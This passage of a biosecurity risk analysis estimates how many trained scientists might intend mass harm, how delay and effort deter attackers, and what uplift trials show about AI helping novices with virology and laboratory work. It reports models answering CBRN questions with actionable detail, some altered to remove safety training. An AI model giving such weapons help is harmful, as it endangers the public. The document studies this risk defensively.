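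Some cases also go undetected. The review *Brave Clarice* points out that some clinicians killed for decades in places where deaths are expected. It also repeats a belief that medicine and nursing have produced more serial killers than any other profession. If so, the reason may be that clinicians have more opportunity to kill, through their access to frail patients, and not that more of them want to.

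These killers chose their victims one at a time, and few of them seem to have wanted a catastrophe. Their rate is therefore a poor guide to how common the intent to cause mass harm is, but the cases show that a skilled person can hold a respected job, seem normal to colleagues and keep killing for many years. Cullen and Shipman were persistent, although each murder took them little effort.

### Violent thoughts and violent acts

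Surveys include people who have never acted, so they avoid the problem of counting only those who did. But they find violent feelings in too many people to be a useful measure of intent. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked American students whether they had ever imagined killing somebody, and most said yes. Almost none of them will ever have killed anyone, and a passing fantasy about a rival is very different from intent to cause mass harm.

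The "need for chaos" scale comes closer to the motive in question. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux devised it to measure a desire to tear down the existing order. It asks people, for example, whether they agree that society should be burned to the ground. People can agree with such a statement out of anger at politicians, out of boredom or as a joke. The study linked high scores to a willingness to share hostile political rumours, which takes only seconds. Nobody has shown that high scorers are more likely to attempt mass murder, and such attempts are too rare for an ordinary survey to detect a link.

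Questionnaires on malevolent traits, such as psychopathy, callousness and sadism, rank people by degree, and even the top 1% of American adults would be more than two million people. High scorers may well be more likely to kill if they had a reason and an opportunity, but that doesn't mean they have a plan or a target.

Surveys can also overstate rare intent, because false positives can outnumber true ones. Suppose one scientist in 100,000 intends mass harm and admits it on a form, and one in 1,000 of the others ticks the same box by mistake or as a joke. There would be about 100 false cases for every true one. If the survey reported that 0.1% of scientists wanted mass death, nearly all of that figure would come from mistakes and jokes.

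Among pilots, survey answers can be roughly compared with acts. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that surveys have found about 4% to 8% of airline pilots have contemplated suicide. Among 200,000 pilots, that is 8,000 to 16,000 people. Deliberate airline crashes have occurred about once every six years, so in an average year roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 of the pilots who have had the thought crashes an airliner. The ratio for thoughts of mass murder might be quite different, but the pilot figures show how misleading it would be to treat a survey percentage as a rate of intent.

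### Whether training removes the wish to kill

If long training filters out people with violent intent, those who qualify should have less of it than other people throughout their careers. If training only delays the intent, or leaves people too busy and hopeful to act, that difference should shrink after they qualify. If training teaches people to hide the intent, they should have violent thoughts about as often as anyone else but disclose them less.

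The pilot surveys are evidence against a selection effect, at least for suicidal thoughts. Pilots report having contemplated suicide at about the same rate as everyone else. Kenedi and colleagues had expected pilots to have a lower suicide rate than the public, because examiners screen them for mental illness and most work with colleagues. Screening may still exclude the most seriously ill people, which surveys of passing thoughts would not detect.

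A career may restrain a person from violence, as Amodei supposes, but there is better evidence that it gives people a strong reason to hide warning signs. Kenedi and colleagues cite studies in which suicidal pilots had concealed their psychiatric history on medical forms, and they warn that fear of losing a livelihood can stop people from seeking treatment. After the Germanwings crash, US and European regulators gave crews more access to psychological care and encouraged them to report problems without fear for their jobs. A biologist whose access to a laboratory depends on seeming stable has the same reason to hide warning signs.

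The offenders' ages are consistent with delay. The five airline pilots in the review whose ages are known were 39 on average, and Ivins was well into his career. But violent crime peaks in the late teens and twenties, so a fair comparison would be between scientists in their forties and other people of that age. Otherwise the effect of ageing would be mistaken for an effect of training.

A direct test would compare life scientists' rate of mass killing with that of people without the training, but the expected number of cases is again too small. Suppose ten of America's roughly 260 million adults commit a public massacre in a typical year, an invented but plausible figure. At the same rate, 550,000 life scientists would be expected to commit 0.7 massacres in 35 years. The chance of seeing none would be almost one half, so the absence of cases would be very weak evidence that life scientists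 are safer than average. Showing that at the usual 95% level would take about 140 years without a case.

The test becomes practical for a much broader group, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, whom Righetti estimates at about 20 million. At the same invented rate, this group would produce about 27 massacres in 35 years if its members were as likely to kill as everyone else, and about 13 if they were half as likely. Checking what each known attacker studied could show which is closer to the truth. The result would apply more to engineers and programmers than to virologists, though, and Gambetta and Hertog's work on violent Islamists suggests that engineers and biologists may differ.

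### Illness, grievance and ideology

Even if the average rate is very low, it may vary between people and over time. Kenedi and colleagues had some background information on 14 of the 18 people who killed others with aircraft or tried to. Four had reports of mental illness, four were in conflict at work, four had trouble in a relationship, three had legal problems and two had financial ones. They found no pattern that would identify a dangerous pilot in advance, and thought the data were too limited to conclude that mental illness played a significant role.

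Risk factors that are common and only moderately harmful do little to explain such rare events. If one scientist in 20 had a condition that made them ten times as likely as others to want mass death, removing its effect entirely would cut the number of such people by only about a third. If the condition were depression, treating every sufferer as a suspect would do great harm, and many would stop seeking help.

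Unlike illness, grievance can spread through a whole profession at once. If mass layoffs, for example, raised the share of scientists who felt badly wronged from one in 20 to one in five, and the grievance again raised each one's risk tenfold, the overall rate would nearly double. That change is modest compared with the 200-fold uncertainty in the case count, but it would matter because it would occur among people who already have both the skill and the access.

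Ideology could change the rate much more. At the National Academies workshop, the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten suggested that polarisation and extremism posed the greatest risk of terrorism. Participants also said, without offering evidence, that terrorist organisations might recruit scientists more easily where reliability programmes were weak. If an organisation recruited several specialists, their cases would be linked, and the Poisson intervals above would be too narrow because they assume that people act independently.

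Nazi Germany is an extreme example. *Brave Clarice* reports that more than half of the country's physicians enrolled under the Nazis, whose medical programme included experimenting on prisoners and murdering them. These doctors had trained for years and had careers to protect, but the state rewarded what it should have punished. Having a career to protect restrains people only while the institutions around them condemn killing. Because the state was responsible for these crimes, this history is weak evidence about lone attackers in a stable democracy, where the rate of harmful intent has presumably stayed much lower.

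### A defensible range

Pilots are the best starting point for an estimate, because they can act immediately on a wish to kill many people. The number of people who have an intent at any moment equals the number who form it each year multiplied by the number of years they keep it. If about 0.8 pilots per million form a wish to crash a full airliner each year and keep it for seven months before acting, about 0.5 per million have it at any one time. If they keep it for 12 years, the figure is about 10 per million. Twelve years is a generous assumption, since it means that a pilot who wanted to kill the passengers flew them safely for more than a decade.

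Perhaps only one in five of these pilots wanted the passengers dead for its own sake, which would lower the bottom of the range to 0.1 per million. But some pilots may want to kill and lose the wish before acting, and others may want to kill but not die. Counting both groups would raise the estimate, which is a reason to keep the upper figure of 10 even though it rests on a generous assumption.

A defensible range for mass-harm intent among trained scientists is therefore about 0.1 to 10 per million at any one time, if biologists resemble pilots. Among 550,000 American life scientists and technicians, the low end implies a one in 18 chance that even one such person exists, and the high end implies five or six such people. The anthrax letters fit most of this range. At the high end, each person with the intent would have had about a one in 190 chance per year of carrying out a fatal biological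 attack. At the low end, the chance would have to be about one in two, which is hard to believe unless Ivins was innocent or did not want mass death. Righetti's assumption that 0.3 in a million biology PhDs try to make a virus each year also fits the pilots' rate, if somewhat more than a third of the biologists who form the intent choose a virus.

This range is wide mostly because people could plausibly keep the intent for months or for years. Uncertainty about how closely biologists resemble pilots, which nobody has tested, widens it nearly as much. The range also doesn't show whether scientists are less likely than other people to have this intent. The ten in a million used earlier for a whole population was an invented figure, and the true one could be above or below the rate for scientists.

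## How effort and delay reduce the number who carry on

The estimated range for scientists is wide largely because nobody knows how long people keep a wish to kill. How long the wish lasts also determines how many of them would still be working on an attack after several months. If most people give up, the long, tedious work of making a biological weapon protects the public even from those who could eventually learn how. An AI system that shortened the work would weaken this protection, even if it taught its user nothing that isn't in books.

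Researchers can't test how effort and delay affect people who want to cause mass death, but they can study what happened when other lethal acts became harder or slower, and how long known attackers took to prepare.

### When a lethal method becomes harder to get

Means restriction is the practice of making a lethal method harder or slower to obtain, and researchers study it by checking whether deaths fall. The best-known case comes from Britain, where household gas was once made from coal and contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. In 1963 it accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next decade suppliers switched to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that suicides fell from about 5,700 in 1963 to about 3,700 in 1975, and that gas suicides almost disappeared.

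This is a before-and-after comparison of one country, so something else could have caused the fall. Some people credited the Samaritans, a telephone helpline that was growing in those years. But suicides by other methods rose by about a tenth over the same period, and a better helpline should have reduced those too. Most people who would have used gas apparently did not switch to another method.

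In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up study of 515 people whom police and others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The main objection is that these people may have been more hesitant than those who jumped, and some of them received psychiatric care afterwards. The study shows that a suicidal crisis often passes, but it can't separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the care.

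Handgun waiting periods are a more direct test of delay. These laws make a buyer wait, typically for two to seven days, before collecting the gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared changes in gun deaths between 1970 and 2014 in US states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states. They estimate that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state.

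States might adopt such laws just when violence is changing for other reasons, so Luca and colleagues also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that required a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. It imposed a waiting period on 19 states that had not chosen one, and the estimated fall in gun homicides was again 17%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons. The evidence on suicide was weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% over the long period, but this result did not hold when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some versions of the analysis also suggested that people partly switched to other methods.

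The main difficulty is that the Brady Act introduced background checks along with the wait. Luca and colleagues separate the two statistically, but their estimate for background checks changes with the model they use. They acknowledge that they could not control for everything that varied between states, such as policing tactics and drug use. They also classified 16 states differently from an earlier study of the same law by Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook. The size of the effect is a little surprising too. A waiting period can stop only people who buy a gun shortly before they kill. If such buyers committed a third of gun homicides, the wait would have had to prevent about half of those killings to produce a 17% fall.

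### Suicide and sudden homicide as guides to planned killing

These studies make it plausible that delay saves lives when the wish to kill is brief. Luca and colleagues explain their result by visceral states such as anger, which usually pass but can push people into acts they would later regret. Mass-harm intent, however, is by definition a settled wish. A five-day wait can give anger time to pass, but it would hardly hinder someone who has been planning a massacre for months.

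The studies also measured the effect of removing a method that was in most British kitchens, which happened with the switch to natural gas. AI might instead make a difficult, unfamiliar method easier, and the people who would then take it up may not resemble those who give up when a familiar method disappears.

Stopping only some attackers also does less good against mass killing than against gun homicide. Preventing 17% of gun homicides saves hundreds of lives a year. A barrier that stopped 94 of every 100 people trying to start an epidemic would leave six, and one of them might kill more people than all 94 would have killed with guns.

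In one respect the comparison may understate the effect of delay. A gun buyer only has to wait a few days, while making a pathogen would take an untrained person months of work, with many failures. If a few days' wait deters some people, that much work should deter many more, unless the people who start are unusually determined.

### How long attackers plan

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI report, used police files on 63 attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2013 to examine how long shooters took to prepare. The planning time was known in 34 cases, and in 26 of these (77%) the shooter had planned for a week or longer. Security Magazine reported that two thirds had planned for at least a month. Getting weapons and equipment took less time. Only 46% of the shooters for whom this was known spent a week or longer on it,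 and 35% of all 63 already owned the gun.

Silver and colleagues left out attacks that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, so their figures describe planned shootings. They also included only cases with detailed files, and the shooters in those cases had killed more people on average than those in the 97 cases they left out. Total planning time includes weeks when a person did little but think about the attack. Someone who broods for a month and then buys a rifle has shown less persistence than someone who spends a month on failed experiments.

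Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, recorded the wide range of things that 119 lone-actor terrorists did to prepare for their attacks or plots. The data cover activities, such as firearms training, more directly than months of work, so Righetti had to convert one into the other to estimate perseverance for his risk model. He judged that about half had made an effort comparable to firearms training and about a quarter an effort comparable to raising money. The share of attackers roughly halved with each higher level of effort, from about 80% to 40% to 20%. He tentatively matched these levels to one, two and four months of work. He describes the conversion as subjective, and most of the cases involved guns or explosives.

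Planning records are biased in two directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Most people who think about an attack for a few weeks and then drop the idea never come to anyone's attention, so the records overstate how persistent people who start planning are. The records also end with the attack, so they understate how long attackers would have kept going. A shooter who was ready after ten days might have been willing to work for a year.

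### The perseverance curve

Righetti combines this evidence into a single curve, which gives the share of people with harmful intent who would keep working on a biological weapon for a given length of time. It starts with people who would put in at least one month of effort, so the share at one month is 100% by definition. After that, half of those who remain drop out each time the duration doubles. The share still working after *t* months is therefore

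*P*(*t*) = 1/*t*

This gives his central estimates of 32% at three months, 16% at six, 8% at 12 and 4% at 24, with slight rounding. He stops at two years because by then a science graduate could be well into a doctorate, and the categories in his model would no longer mean much.

He checked the curve against several kinds of evidence. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who worked with him, estimated how long 13 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and 14 other lone-attacker plots lasted. He also used a forecasting survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and, as a rough check, data on how long ordinary people stick with diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. The table shows the percentage still persisting after each period.

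| Evidence | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central estimate | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| His 90% range | 20 to 60 | 7 to 40 | 2 to 30 | 1 to 20 |
| Survey medians, as given in his main text | 35 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Biosecurity experts in the same survey, as given in his appendix | 50 | 20 | 8 | – |
| Superforecasters, as given in his appendix | 50 | 25 | 8 | – |
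| 13 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots | at least 46 | at least 38 | at least 23 | at least 8 |
| 14 other lone-attacker plots | at least 67 | at least 33 | at least 7 | at least 7 |
| New Year's resolutions | at most 65 | at most 49 | at most 48 | – |

The figures for plots are lower limits because arrests ended many plots that might otherwise have continued. But they cover only discovered plots, which tends to make them too high. Righetti treats the figures for resolutions as an upper limit because people exaggerate how well they keep them, though he grants that terrorists may be more motivated than dieters.

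In Righetti's main text, the survey medians are close to his curve for the first six months, then fall below it, to 5% at 12 months and 1% at 24. He suggests that people might give up on making an epidemic weapon sooner than on other kinds of attack because of the difficulty. His appendix gives higher medians for the same survey, and he doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the main text counts everyone with harmful intent and the appendix counts only those who persist for a month. If about 70% persist that long, the two sets of figures nearly agree.

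Righetti's curve has many more people continuing for a year than a constant dropout rate would give, because the rate of dropping out falls over time. On this curve, someone who has already worked for six months has an even chance of working for another six. If people instead dropped out at a constant monthly rate, and 32% of those who lasted one month were still working at three months, only 0.2% of them would last a year, 40 times fewer than on Righetti's curve.

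This pattern would arise if the group mixed many casual starters with a few very determined people, which seems realistic. Righetti reports that curves of this type fit all 11 sets of estimates fairly well. That is weaker support than it sounds, because some sets contain only three or four points, which almost any smooth falling curve would fit.

Righetti also applies the same curve to everyone, from biology PhDs to people with no scientific training. He notes that trained people might carry on for longer because they expect to succeed. If so, the reduction for people who give up should be smaller for experts and larger for novices, which would narrow the gap between today's risk and the risk if everyone had AI help.

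### If AI turns a year's work into three months

Righetti illustrates the effect of speed with an example of ten people who would each spend at least a month on a weapon, two of whom would spend three months. He assumes that a month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and that three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8. If AI lets everyone make three attempts in one month, the expected number rises to 10 × 50% = 5. The whole increase comes from the eight who would have stopped after a month, since the other two would have made three attempts anyway.

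Suppose a task takes 12 months and 100 people would put in at least one month. On Righetti's central curve, eight of them would finish. If AI cut the task to three months, four times as many would finish. The result depends on how steeply the curve falls. If the number of people still working after *t* months is proportional to 1/*t*ᵃ, cutting the time by a factor of *s* multiplies the number who finish by *s*ᵃ. Righetti's best guess for *a* is 1, and his 90% range is 0.5 to 1.55.

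| Curve | Finish a 12-month task | Finish a 3-month task | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drop-out (*a* = 0.5) | 29 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 2 times |
| Righetti's best guess (*a* = 1) | 8 | 32 | 4 times |
| Fast drop-out (*a* = 1.55) | 2 | 18 | nearly 9 times |
| Survey medians in the main text | 5 | 35 | 7 times |

Delay protects the public more when people give up quickly than when they give up slowly, so an AI system that removes the delay multiplies the risk more when they give up quickly. As with the negative correlation between intent and skill, the largest multiple goes with the lowest starting point. Only 18 people finish the faster task on the fast curve, compared with 58 on the slow curve, despite the much larger proportional increase on the fast curve.

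A fourfold saving of time is probably an overestimate. AI can shorten the time spent on reading, planning and troubleshooting, but it can't make cells grow faster or deliveries arrive sooner. If reading and planning took four of the 12 months, and AI cut that to one, the task would still take nine months. The number who finished would then rise from 8 to 11 in 100.

Righetti similarly concludes that an AI system would greatly increase the number of expected successes only if it brought success within reach of people who stop after three to six months. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after 12. Combined with the estimates of persistence, this implies that people who work for at least six months account for about 85% of the expected successes. An AI system that helped only those people would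 add little. Speed would also affect whether people start, because a person who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than one who expects three months and a 20% chance. The curve leaves out this effect because it counts only people who have already put in a month.

### When AI keeps a discouraged person going

AI could also change how long people persist. A novice whose experiments fail for six weeks has few people to ask, since the questions would alarm most experts. An AI system that explained each failure and suggested what to try next might keep the person going. On Righetti's curve, half the remaining people drop out each time the duration doubles. If AI help reduced that dropout rate to 30%, about 28% would last a year instead of 8%. Shortening the work to about three and a half months would have the same effect.

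No study has measured this effect in people with violent intent, and its size depends on why they stop. A good assistant could reduce failure and boredom. But people also give up because they find a job, recover from depression, run out of money or calm down, and help with laboratory work changes none of that. If the wish to kill usually fades for reasons unrelated to the work, AI would add to the danger mainly by letting people finish before it fades, and less by encouraging them.

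AI help could also discourage people. Someone who believes that a weapon is easy to make might learn from an honest answer that it would take a year and probably fail. Repeated refusals or bad advice might also put them off. But a person discouraged from making a virus may still kill in another way. Righetti suggests that many would give up on biology because other methods, such as explosives, are easier. Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after its failures with biological agents. Diverting someone to another weapon still helps if that weapon kills fewer people, whereas waiting periods seem to reduce the number of people who kill at all.

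### Longer projects give more chances of detection

Delay also protects the public by giving other people time to notice. In 64% of the cases Gill and colleagues studied, family or friends knew the person intended to commit a terrorist act. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (2018), Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues examined 55 lone attackers and found that most were poor at keeping secrets and gave away their motives or abilities months or even years beforehand. Silver and colleagues found that 56% of active shooters had told someone they meant to do harm.

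A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In the FBI cases, the people who noticed worrying behaviour most often spoke to the future shooter about it, and in 54% of the cases at least one of them did nothing. Someone told the police in 41% of the cases, but the attacks still happened. These samples leave out most of the plots that a relative or a teacher quietly stopped, so they make warnings look less useful than they are.

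Some attackers give almost no warning. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study, describes how the man who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 avoided stating any violent plan online until about a minute before he began shooting. He had long posted extremist views, but far too many people were doing the same for his posts to single him out.

Righetti cites figures on how long American terrorists remained free after their first preparatory act. Lone attackers remained free for 1,900 days on average, and 80% for more than a year. Members of groups remained free for 370 days on average, and half for more than a year. If the risk of arrest is constant over time, a lone attacker has about an 83% chance of avoiding arrest during a 12-month project and a 95% chance during a three-month one. Cutting the project from 12 months to three would therefore raise the number of lone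 attackers who avoid arrest by only about 15%, compared with the fourfold increase from persistence. A group with an even chance of avoiding arrest for a year has about an 84% chance of avoiding it for three months, so a shorter project would help it more.

These calculations suggest that, for lone attackers, discouragement protects the public more than detection does. However, the figures cover people who were eventually arrested, and Righetti notes that it is unclear how much those people did that was illegal before their arrest. Making a pathogen at home might also attract more attention than most plots, because it requires unusual purchases and equipment. But inspectors found an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, in 2022 or 2023 only because of a building violation.

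### Patient groups

Ideological groups are the clearest case of people carrying on despite delay. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, proposed using aircraft as weapons to Osama bin Laden in 1996. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan because of its scale and complexity, and bin Laden approved it only about two years later. Three of the four hijacker pilots began flight training in the United States in 2000, more than a year before the attack. A perseverance rate of 8% after a year would describe these men very poorly.

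A group can continue after some of its members quit. Some of the men chosen for September 11 backed out, and al-Qaeda sent others. If each person has an 8% chance of lasting a year, a lone plotter usually won't, but a group can continue for as long as it has the recruits and money to replace those who leave. Members also encourage one another, and leaving can be dangerous; Aum Shinrikyo, for example, killed a follower who tried to get out. Righetti based his curve on records of lone attackers, which don't reflect these effects, and he intends it only for individuals and very small groups.

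Some loners are just as patient. Kaczynski kept up his bombing campaign for 17 years, and Righetti remarks that if everyone were like Kaczynski, they would all eventually become experts. He also cites a finding that lone attackers who have little contact with other extremists plan for longer and choose more destructive weapons than other lone attackers. The people who would persist with a pathogen could therefore be a small group unlike the average attacker.

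If attackers like these would finish the work anyway, AI would add little by shortening it, except that it could give them time for more attempts. Suppose a group is willing to work for five years, and each attempt takes a year and has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of its five attempts succeeds is about 23%. If AI cut each attempt to three months, the group could make 20 attempts, and the chance would rise to about 64%. This assumes that the attempts are independent. But Aum's biological attacks failed repeatedly, perhaps for the same few reasons each time, and a group like that would gain less from extra attempts than from advice on what it was doing wrong.

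## Controlled trials of what AI adds for people without training

Saving time helps a beginner only if the beginner can do the work. Amodei's argument holds only if an AI system can greatly raise an untrained person's skill. Researchers test this by giving some volunteers both an AI system and the internet, and others only the internet. Two such studies, published in February 2026, seem at first to contradict each other. In one, AI users were no more likely than the others to complete a series of laboratory tasks. In the other, AI users with no training in biology answered virology questions better than virologists did.

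### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of laboratory work. It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

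Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had safety training but no lessons in biology, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

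Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. They struggled more with assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

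Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest loss and a large gain. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 and the top of the interval was 2.35, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% completion rate to about 15%. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers had not planned it in advance.

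The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its designers had expected success rates of 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against Amodei's remark that AI might have doubled the likelihood of success by then.

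Most people who work on the subject had expected higher success rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts from 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, at 30% and 40%.

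Five beginners in the internet group, or one in 15, completed all three tasks without AI, but hardly anyone believes that one in 15 such people could make a biological weapon. The trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA work, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. Expert forecasters in Righetti's survey gave a science graduate only a 0.8% chance of making a virus in three months, which gives some idea of how much the trial left out.

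### Beginners who outscored virologists

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), comes from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The study gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. One set was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has expert-written questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Each question offers several statements, and the answer counts only if the person picks every correct one and no others. Random guessing on a question with four statements would be right about one time in 16.

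Beginners with only the internet scored 5.1% on this test, close to guessing. Beginners with AI scored 27.7%, and virologists without AI scored 22.2%. The table also includes results from the laboratory trial. Its first two rows come from Hong and colleagues and the rest from Zhang and colleagues.

| Task | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – |
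| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues found that, across all eight sets, AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. They report that AI made beginners 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

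The samples were small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer computing problems. The comparison with experts isn't quite even, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the problem in the table's last row, everyone had the published paper that explained the method, and AI users scored no better than the others. This suggests that AI may mainly have helped beginners find the right information, although the researchers made mistakes in setting up that problem, which makes the comparison less reliable.

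### Why both results can be true

An expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed that something is wrong, described it in the right terms and set out the possible explanations. A beginner at a bench has to notice that the cells look unhealthy, and may not know what healthy cells look like. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about people who lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the next question. In their trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what the hands should be doing.

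Using AI well is also a skill. In the Scale AI study, models working alone often did better than the beginners who were using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model scored 43.8% when researchers first published the test, according to the review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, while beginners with several models to choose from scored 27.7%. In the laboratory, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

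AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but they weren't more likely to complete the whole sequence. One reason, in Sandberg and Nelson's model, is that the hardest step limits overall success. AI multiplied success at growing cells by about 1.25. If it didn't help with the other two tasks, and success in one task did not affect the others, the share completing all three would rise from 6.6% to about 8%, or from five people to six in a group of 77.

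Tests that grade a model's answers are even less direct evidence of what a person can do. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put questions based on terrorist activity to 27 models, and its director, Adam Hadley, reported the results in CTC Sentinel (2026). Around a third of the almost 2,500 graded answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Fifteen of the models produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine produced answers accurate enough to act on.

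These results show that refusals often fail, but they don't measure how many people could use the answers. The sample also leaned towards models that anyone can download, including two that third parties had altered to remove their safety training. Hadley argues that small amounts of help add up over a long conversation, partly because the model encourages the user. The laboratory trial tested the technical part of this claim, since AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day for eight weeks. The help did not lead to more completed projects. It might add up for a weapon that takes fewer steps, such as a simple explosive, and the trial did not measure encouragement to violence.

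Some researchers think the laboratory trial understates the danger. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that argues the barrier of hands-on knowledge is exaggerated and found that current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus. Inaccurate guidance was one of the 2025 models' shortcomings, so this finding is a good reason to expect better results from newer models. Only a trial with people can show whether a beginner could follow the guidance.

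### Whether trained people gain more

If intent and skill are negatively correlated, that would keep protecting the public only if AI mainly helped people who already have some training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect specialists to gain speed and breadth more than new abilities. This is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of biology gained more from AI, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task. Their participants had signed up as beginners, so the most experienced differed little from the least experienced.

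In an earlier OpenAI evaluation, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students planned parts of a biological threat on paper, with or without GPT-4. Accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only a hint that trained people gain more from AI, and the model is now very old. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. Righetti, who helped run the trial with beginners, wrote in a post for the research organisation METR (2026) that researchers should start piloting such studies now. He expects them to be much harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

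The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven leading AI developers to report an uplift trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial measured planning on paper, where AI seems to help most.

In 2026, Anthropic has expressed more concern about capable attackers than about incapable ones. It wrote in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In the card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, it described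 the uplift as limited for people who otherwise lack the ability, and said it was uncertain about the uplift for people who already have expertise.

These statements reflect a company's judgement of its own products more than any measured success rate. They are also hard to reconcile with the precautions it takes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical backgrounds. It has since treated several models as giving such people significant help with known weapons, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Failing to rule out such help is different from finding that a model provides it. A newsletter article, *Behold Mythos!*, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos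 5 to make such weapons.

MCNAIR adds that Anthropic now concentrates on whether its models can replace or speed up expert researchers, since it already assumes that they help beginners. That priority is sensible for a company choosing safeguards, but it leaves the evidence thin on how much AI helps people with little training, which Amodei's argument depends on. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also expects experts to gain, arguing that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" by letting them test far more designs than before. If the gains go mainly to experts, AI will increase the harm a rare skilled attacker could do without adding many new attackers.

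### Trials with 2026 models

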